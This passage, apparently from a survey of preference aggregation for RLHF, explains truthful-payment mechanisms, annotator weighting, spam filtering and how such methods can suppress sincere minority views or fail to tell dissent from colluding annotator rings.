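
The remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory:

charge = others' total if the group had not taken part − others' total now

Both totals include the drift penalty. Suppose the legal department values model M at $10,000 and model N at $4,000, while the support department values them at $5,000 and $8,000. M wins with a total of $15,000. Without the legal department, support would have had N, so legal pays the $3,000 that support loses. If support claims that N is worth $12,000, it gets N but has to pay the $6,000 that legal loses. That leaves support with $2,000, less than the $5,000 it would have had by reporting its true values.

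Calculating the charges exactly takes an extra training run for each group, to find out what would have happened without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two options that need less compute. Comparing the final model with versions saved during training takes almost no extra compute but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges. If the reward models contain errors of at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

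They tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with two simulated groups. In one test the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones, and in the other they wanted different qualities in summaries. To save computation, the researchers chose among blends of already trained models. When there were no charges, groups gained by overstating their size or reporting preferences further from the other group's than their real ones, but once they had to pay the charges, honesty was best in every case. The first finding is more informative because the theory guarantees the second.

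This approach suits customers better than hired annotators. A developer could pay annotators a fixed fee and deduct the charges, which would leave their incentives unchanged because the fee doesn't depend on their reports. But the method needs a money value for every outcome, and someone who cares enough about the model's politics can pay the charge. It is also open to collusion. Suppose two departments would each gain $4,000 from N, and a third would gain $10,000 from M. If the first two each claim $20,000, N wins and neither pays, because N would still have won if either one of them had been left out.

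Other researchers have continued to study payments. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines annotators' reported opinions using a mechanism designed to make honest reporting their best choice. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG payments to learning from preferences.

### Weighting annotators by past accuracy

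A developer who learns the right answers later can pay in influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have annotators report a probability that response A is better. After each round, the developer observes which response customers actually preferred and updates each annotator's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

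The squared error is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they didn't. An annotator who believes the chance is 70% expects an error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so exaggerating reduces their influence. For five annotators and 100 rounds, the paper's α is about 0.12, which gives an annotator with an average error of 0.10 nearly 12 times the final weight of one with an average error of 0.30.

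Hao and Duan measure regret, the extra error compared with following the best annotator from the start. Under their method, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average per round approaches zero. With the mean or the median, regret can grow in proportion to T. In simulations with artificial annotators and randomly generated preferences, average regret fell towards zero only under their method.

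Convergence may be slow, though. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a longer version of the work, Hao and Duan (2026) prove a bound of 3 × √(T × ln N / 2), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of annotators. For five annotators and 100 rounds, this is 0.27 per round, while a developer who ignored everyone and always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.25. If rounds are weekly, as in the paper's example, 100 of them take almost two years.

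The newer paper also shows that similar weighting schemes can reward lying. When the developer infers accuracy from agreement, as Dawid and Skene's method does, annotators gain by following the majority. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, multiplies each annotator's weight by e^(−η × error) and rewards exaggeration. With η at 1, an annotator who believes the probability is 70% does best to report about 81%. The abstract reports significant gains over other schemes in fine-tuning experiments on real-world datasets.

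Each annotator's weight depends only on their own reports and the outcomes, so colluders can't raise one another's weights by agreeing. But Hao and Duan assume that annotators want as much weight as possible, whereas steerers want weight so that they can influence the model. In the example above, an annotator with an average error of 0.10 who reversed their reports on a chosen 5% of pairs would keep about 70% of the weight they would have had by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that annotators care about the trained model.

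The need for later outcomes limits the method even more. The 2026 paper applies it to questions whose answers sensors can later verify, such as whether a road is congested, and says that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such verification. Different customers prefer different answers in the necklace pair. Scoring annotators against customers' choices would reward them for predicting what customers want rather than reporting their own preferences.

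### Letting a random annotator decide

Wojtowicz and colleagues return to rules without payments or later outcomes. They describe every strategyproof rule as a menu. The other annotators' reports determine which outcomes are available to an annotator, and the rule selects the one that annotator likes most. In the medical-advice example, the other four reports give the person who wants 60 a menu of outcomes from 30 to 40, and the median gives them 40.

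Researchers have studied two kinds of strategyproof rule for a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses. One takes a vote on each choice and counts only which response each annotator prefers, so nobody can exaggerate the strength of a preference. The other, random dictatorship, follows a randomly chosen annotator. It doesn't require a separate model for each annotator, because a single model that answers with the right probabilities can match each annotator's expected reward under the rule, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Neither rule requires the box assumption.

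Ordinary RLHF, which trains one reward model on everyone's pooled labels, is close to drawing a random annotator for each choice and copying their label. The two have the same average effect on everyone's reward if training and use involve the same mix of choices. Pooled training is strategyproof when honest annotators always choose the response they prefer. With noisier labels, an annotator who would honestly pick response A 73% of the time gains by picking it every time.

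This result differs from the earlier example, where Cy changed the winner with two false labels, because the developer uses the reward model differently. In Cy's example, the developer always used the top-scoring response, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the trained model chooses between responses with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Training with a small drift penalty moves a language model towards always choosing the top-scoring response, so the reassuring result may not apply to a model trained this way.

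Random dictatorship also ignores how much people care. If nine annotators prefer A by 1 point each and a tenth prefers B by 10, the rule chooses A 90% of the time and does worse than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit. But on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would have been worse off under this rule than with random choices, and the same was true under pooled RLHF and even under the model with the highest total reward.

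The annotators in these tests had no reason to expect that lying would help them, so the tests measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule when people are honest. Random dictatorship also doesn't prevent vote trading. If it decided each feature separately in the earlier example, Ada and Ben would each still gain 1.33 points from their deal.

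## When a minority view is treated as error

If a rule follows a randomly chosen annotator, a group that makes up 30% of the annotators gets its way about 30% of the time. Most other methods give the group less influence. Reliability models flag annotators who disagree with everyone else, and that includes people with unusual tastes.

### From a gap of 0.66 to a gap of 2.20

Suppose that on some prompts 70% of annotators prefer a detailed response, A, and 30% prefer a short one, B. Each annotator chooses the response they prefer 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake 10% of the time. Then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the pooled labels favour A, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. That is slightly too small, because without the mistakes 70% of the labels would favour A and the gap would be ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

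A model with signed trust can end up much further away. If it gives the minority negative trust, it counts their votes for B as votes for A. Then 90% of the labels favour A (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9), and the gap becomes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

| What the developer does with the minority's labels | Share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them equally | 66% | 0.66 |
| Counts them at half weight | 76% | 1.15 |
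| Drops them | 90% | 2.20 |
| Inverts them | 90% | 2.20 |

Dropping and inverting lead to the same gap because both leave only the majority's view. The gap would therefore be 2.20 whether 5% or 45% of annotators preferred B.

The larger gap does the most harm when style competes with another quality. Suppose B is also more accurate, and the reward model adds one point for accuracy. With the pooled labels, B scores 0.34 higher than A, but with the inverted labels, A scores 1.20 higher than B, so everyone gets the less accurate answer.

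Inverting labels works well when the question has a correct answer. When Shejole and colleagues added spammers to their passage-difficulty data, methods that estimate trust held up much better than plain Bradley-Terry, as they had on FaceAge. If a worker reliably picks the easier passage as the harder one, inverting their labels gives the correct ones. But if an annotator sincerely prefers short answers, inverting their labels records a preference they don't have.

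How much a model discounts minority annotators depends on how often the groups disagree, because it usually gives each annotator one reliability value for all prompts. If the groups disagree on a fifth of prompts, a minority annotator matches the majority's answer 74% of the time. The log-odds rule then gives that annotator a weight of 1.05, slightly less than half the majority's 2.20. The weight reaches zero when the groups disagree on half the prompts. Beyond that it turns negative, and the model counts the minority's labels as evidence for the opposite answers.

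Some methods give less weight to the disputed pair instead of the annotator. RGPO, from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, would give a 66-to-34 split among equally reliable annotators a weight of 0.54, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. But it still trains on a single winner, so if it infers that A is better, every update from that pair pushes towards A, only less strongly. It also discards the pairs it classes as ties, which made up 32% of HelpSteer2, up from 12% with equal votes. According to the preprint, the inferred "true preference" isn't meant to force one objectively correct answer, but this training gives the reward model no signal that people were divided.

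### What spam filters remove

Many projects skip the weighting and remove the annotators with the lowest scores. To test this, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still included known spammers. They considered 22 and found two they could use. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, a survey, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of the work, and 40 of them were spammers. In both datasets, every participant responded to every item.

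The researchers ranked annotators in three ways and removed the lowest-scoring ones, a few at a time. One ranking used the competence estimate from MACE, a model by Hovy and colleagues that treats an annotator as either trying or spamming. Another used each annotator's average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators. The third used CrowdTruth, which scores people by their agreement with others but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items.

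On DICES-350, MACE and kappa classified annotators more accurately than the baseline of removing nobody, but only while they removed less than 10% of the crowd. The best cutoff was 2% to 4%, or three to five people. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than the baseline as it removed more people. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method beat the baseline at any cutoff. Removing a genuine annotator lowers accuracy by as much as removing a spammer raises it, so at least half of the people each method removed from that survey were genuine, whatever the cutoff.

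Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average label on each item with the average among genuine annotators only. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, every method widened the gap between the two averages. Most methods also made the remaining labels less varied, CrowdTruth most of all. The filters removed people who disagreed and left many spammers in.

Real spammers were less random than the three methods, kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE, assume. Most had answer patterns that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When the researchers replaced the real spammers with simulated ones who clicked at random, all three methods worked well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed, because someone who always says "safe" agrees with other people quite often. MACE caught all of these spammers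 on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers looked competent.

This evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spammer labels came from the original researchers' checks, which may contain mistakes. But other work supports the same conclusion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene on safety ratings, including DICES-350, and found that it treated legitimate dissent as incompetence and shifted the results towards "unsafe". This happened with both sparse and complete data, so collecting more labels wouldn't have helped. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the problem to the assumption that each item has one true label.

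Higher agreement after filtering is weak evidence that a filter worked. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, eight workers labelled each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.80. The researchers found by manual inspection that several prolific workers weren't reading the posts. They scored each worker by how often that worker matched the majority of the other seven, removed the low scorers and had the work redone, and agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. The manual inspection is good evidence that some workers were cheating, but the rise in agreement isn't, because removing people who disagree raises agreement whatever their reasons. Most posts were "neither", so a worker who clicked "neither" every time would have scored well.

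*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) gives a similar example from AffectNet, a collection of face photographs. Agreement on how pleasant an expression was rose substantially when the analysis included only images for which annotators had already agreed on the emotion. The paper also discusses one unusual annotator, A2, and concludes that deciding whether to keep or drop such an annotator is harder than it looks.

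### Filtering people who contradict themselves

A filter can instead flag annotators whose own ratings are inconsistent, which seems fairer to a minority. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how this would affect the harm ratings in the PluriHarms dataset. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, 100 annotators each rated 150 prompts that were chosen partly because people were likely to disagree about them.

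Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy and calculated, for each annotator,

inconsistency = variance of their ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of their ratings

They then simulated a small project. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority verdict, with 50 out of 100 as the cutoff for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure, that filtering flips 18.6% of prompts, appears to add these two counts together (28 of 150).

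That is still a large effect, though ordinary prompts would probably flip less often than ones selected for disagreement, and any two halves of a crowd will differ on some close cases. The harder problem is that the filter may remove some of the more careful readers, because it penalizes variance within a theme. An annotator who rates a question about preventing self-harm at 10 and a request for instructions at 95 has high variance within that theme. If they draw the same distinction in every theme, their inconsistency score will be near 1, the value for random grouping. Someone who judges mainly by topic, and rates everything about self-harm at 90 and everything about privacy at 30, scores as very consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful.

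The filter removes the more permissive point of view, but it doesn't single out a recognisable group of people, because demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### When guessing the majority's answer pays better

Payments can suppress a minority view before anyone fits a statistical model to the labels. Suppose Ada belongs to the 30% who prefer short answers, and she recognises a prompt on which most people will prefer the long one. The table shows her expected score for reporting each answer if everyone else is honest.

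| Payment | Reports B, her own view | Reports A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random colleague | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Bonus minus cross-item penalty, shuffled pairs | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Truth serum, others predict 34% for B | 0 | 0 |
| Truth serum, others predict 25% for B | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Truth serum, others predict 45% for B | −0.28 | 0.18 |

The truth serum rows give the information score for a large group. If everyone in the minority followed the incentives under plain agreement and reported A, with the usual slips, 90% of the labels would favour A. The fitted gap would be 2.20, the same as if a model had inverted the minority's honest labels, but the developer would have no record that anyone disagreed.

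Rewarding annotators simply for agreeing with each other discourages Ada from reporting her view, because she expects to be outnumbered. She is in the same position as a customer in an example from Faltings and colleagues, who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation.

The cross-item penalty corrects for answers that are rare in general. In the earlier safety example, an annotator who thinks a response is unsafe expects 38% of colleagues to agree, while 26% say "unsafe" on an average response. An honest "unsafe" therefore earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 on average, and a false "safe" loses the same amount.

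Ada's case is different because most colleagues give the opposite answer from the one her group prefers. Shuffling the pairs makes both labels equally common, so the penalty is 0.5 whatever she reports, and her expected reward exceeds it only if she gives the majority's answer. If a fifth of prompts are contested, she still earns about 0.23 per item by answering honestly throughout, but she would earn about 0.29 by giving the majority's answer on the contested ones.

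The truth serum helps Ada only if others underestimate her group. If everyone already knows the split, it pays the same for either answer, so Ada has no financial reason to be honest. If people overestimate her group, perhaps because its members are vocal, it pays her more if she hides her view.

### Peer prediction for people with different tastes

In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (2020), Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues designed a payment for crowds like this. Radanovic and Faltings had shown that when annotators differ and report only labels, no payment can make honesty strictly best for all of them unless the developer knows how their opinions are distributed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimate those distributions from labels on many items.

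The method extends correlated agreement. Because annotators differ, each pair could need its own table of which labels count as a match, which would mean 25,651 tables for 227 annotators. The method instead sorts annotators into groups with similar habits and learns one table for each pair of groups, including each group paired with itself, so two groups need only three tables.

In one example, annotators p and q tend to agree with each other, r and s tend to agree with each other, and the two pairs tend to disagree. The method learns to count opposite labels from different pairs as a match. If p is honest, p's expected payment is 0.30 when compared with q, 0.30 with r and 0.10 with s, or 0.23 on average. A rule that counted only identical labels as a match would pay p −0.03.

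The same approach works for students who grade one another's essays. The method might learn to match an A from a student who gives only top or bottom marks with a B from an accurate grader, or with an E from a contrarian who swaps good and bad marks. It rewards the contrarian because the swapped marks are informative. It doesn't determine whose marks are right, so the developer still has to decide how to combine the labels.

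Agarwal and colleagues prove that no coordinated strategy beats honesty by more than the error in the groups plus the error in the tables. In the example, the error in the groups is 0.2, nearly as large as the average honest payment. Honesty is still the best strategy there because every combination has the right sign. On eight real crowdsourcing datasets, using a small number of groups kept the error small.

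The method would help Ada only if the groups disagreed on most prompts. If they disagree on a fifth of them, their labels still match more often than chance across the whole batch. The method then counts identical labels as a match between the groups, and Ada loses 0.16 for each honest answer on a contested prompt, as before. The proof excludes this case by assuming that annotators can't tell the items apart beforehand and treat them all alike. A developer could learn a separate table for each topic, but each table would need enough labels of its own.

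### What a median does to 30%

The median limits the effect of exaggeration, but it can also leave a sincere minority with no influence. If 70 people want 20% of medical answers to include advice to see a doctor and 30 people want 80%, the median is 20%. It would still be 20% if 49 of the 100 people wanted 80%. When annotators choose between A and B, the median is the majority's choice, so the minority loses on every prompt where the two groups disagree.

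A 30% group has some influence on the median when the other ratings are spread out. If 30 of 100 annotators give the top rating, the median falls at the 71st percentile of the other 70 ratings instead of the 50th. The median limits how far those 30 can move the result, whether they are colluding or sincere.

### Separate answers for separate groups

A developer who expects groups of annotators to differ can use a model that allows more than one correct answer per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each item has one true label per group. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore keeps a high competence score.

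NUTMEG was tested on simulated crowds of 150 annotators, 20% of them in the minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. The share of items on which the groups disagreed ranged from 0 to 100%, and up to a quarter of labels were spam. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene, MACE and majority voting got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers without losing much accuracy on the majority's.

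NUTMEG needs enough labels from the minority. With 10% spam and a fifth of items divisive, it needed five labels per item to recover 92% of the answers of a 30% minority. That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving the minority the majority's true answers would be right 80% of the time. For a 10% minority, NUTMEG would need more than 15 labels per item. With only five, an average of 59% of items get no label from a 10% group, compared with 17% for a 30% group. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

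Results with real annotators were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how people of different ages, genders, races and education levels would rate text. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than training on the raw labels or on labels from majority voting or MACE. For offensiveness there were no significant differences, and the researchers suspect that opinions didn't vary systematically between those groups.

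Demographic groups may not match differences in preference, since people who like short answers needn't share an age or gender. *Agreement-Based Clustering to Model Annotator Perspectives in Subjective NLP Tasks* (2026) instead groups annotators by how they label. NUTMEG assumes a single right answer within each group, however the developer defines the groups, so it can treat a dissenter in a small group as mistaken, just as a method without groups can treat the whole group.

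A further step is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the main example, the majority's model would fit a gap of 2.20 and the minority's would fit −2.20. The average weighted by group size is 0.88, close to the 0.85 that matches a 70-to-30 split. The minority's model has only 30% of the labels, so its sampling error is about 1.8 times that of a model trained on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) connects personalised reward models with hierarchical statistical methods, which use everyone's data to stabilise the estimates for small groups. This reduces the error but pulls the minority's estimates towards the majority's.

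Personalisation captures real differences between people. *PluriHarms* reports that it significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings, though considerable room for improvement remains. But someone still has to decide which personalised model serves each user, and a chatbot that behaves the same way for everyone needs a rule for combining the models. Colluding annotators can also exploit personalisation by claiming to belong to a group with few real annotators, so that the system treats their labels as that group's view.

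### Dissent and collusion can look identical

All these remedies assume that the 30% are sincere. Suppose instead that everyone prefers A, but 30% of the accounts belong to a ring that has agreed to report B on the same prompts. Each member randomly reports A instead 10% of the time. Every possible set of labels is then exactly as likely as with a sincere minority.

A careless ring may be detectable. If its members all submit the same list, they agree on every contested prompt, while two sincere members of the minority would agree on 82%. The ring can remove that difference by adding independent errors to each member's list, and it loses almost nothing by doing so.

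No rule that uses only labels can then keep the sincere group and reject the ring. The right estimate of the share who prefer A is 70% if the minority is sincere and 100% if it is a ring. The rule gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of them. More labels don't help. A developer who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that such a group is a ring should still think so after a million labels.

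The reliable-majority condition assumes that the smaller group is wrong, whether or not it is sincere. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues uses the developer's own ratings instead, so on a question of taste it keeps the ratings of whichever group agrees with the developer.

### What outside information can establish

Known-answer items can show whether the 30% read the responses and can judge clear cases. If they get 95% of these items right, laziness doesn't explain their other answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such items, along with records such as the time spent on each task. Neither shows that a preference is sincere, because a ring can work carefully on everything except its chosen topic. When the disputed question is factual, such as a drug dose, the developer can look up the answer and doesn't need to know anyone's motives.

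Platform records are weaker evidence of a worker's reliability than they seem. *Brexit Means Brexit* used only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and 98% approval, but the researchers explain that employers are reluctant to reject bad work because workers may retaliate on review sites.

Asking annotators for reasons helps to separate dissent from mistakes. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes a method that adds a round in which annotators explain their labels, so that researchers can tell a defensible reading from a misreading. For example, "the user asked for a yes or no" is an intelligible reason to prefer the short answer. Reasons can also show that two people understood the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while answering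 a different question from someone who takes it to mean "supportive". But explanations take time, and colluding annotators can share a script or have a chatbot write a different explanation for each of them.

Some annotators have no view on an item, and their guesses can look like dissent. Letting them mark the item as very unclear prevents some of these guesses. Annotators for GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, used this option in 3,411 of 211,225 cases.

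Identity checks prevent one person from using many accounts, but they don't prevent friends from agreeing on how to answer. Random sampling protects better because a coordinated group can't choose who gets invited. If a developer draws 200 people at random from a large population and 60 of them prefer B, about 30% of the population would answer that way, give or take six percentage points. A coordinated group that makes up 1% of the population would have almost no chance of filling 60 of the 200 places.

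A developer who already has a suspicious dataset can apply this test to the contested prompts alone, showing each to 100 new people drawn at random. About 34 of them should choose B if the minority is sincere, but only about ten should, all by accident, if it was a ring. The test can't detect a shortcut that is common in the general population. If 30% of people would paste in the same chatbot's answer, about 30% of the new sample would too.
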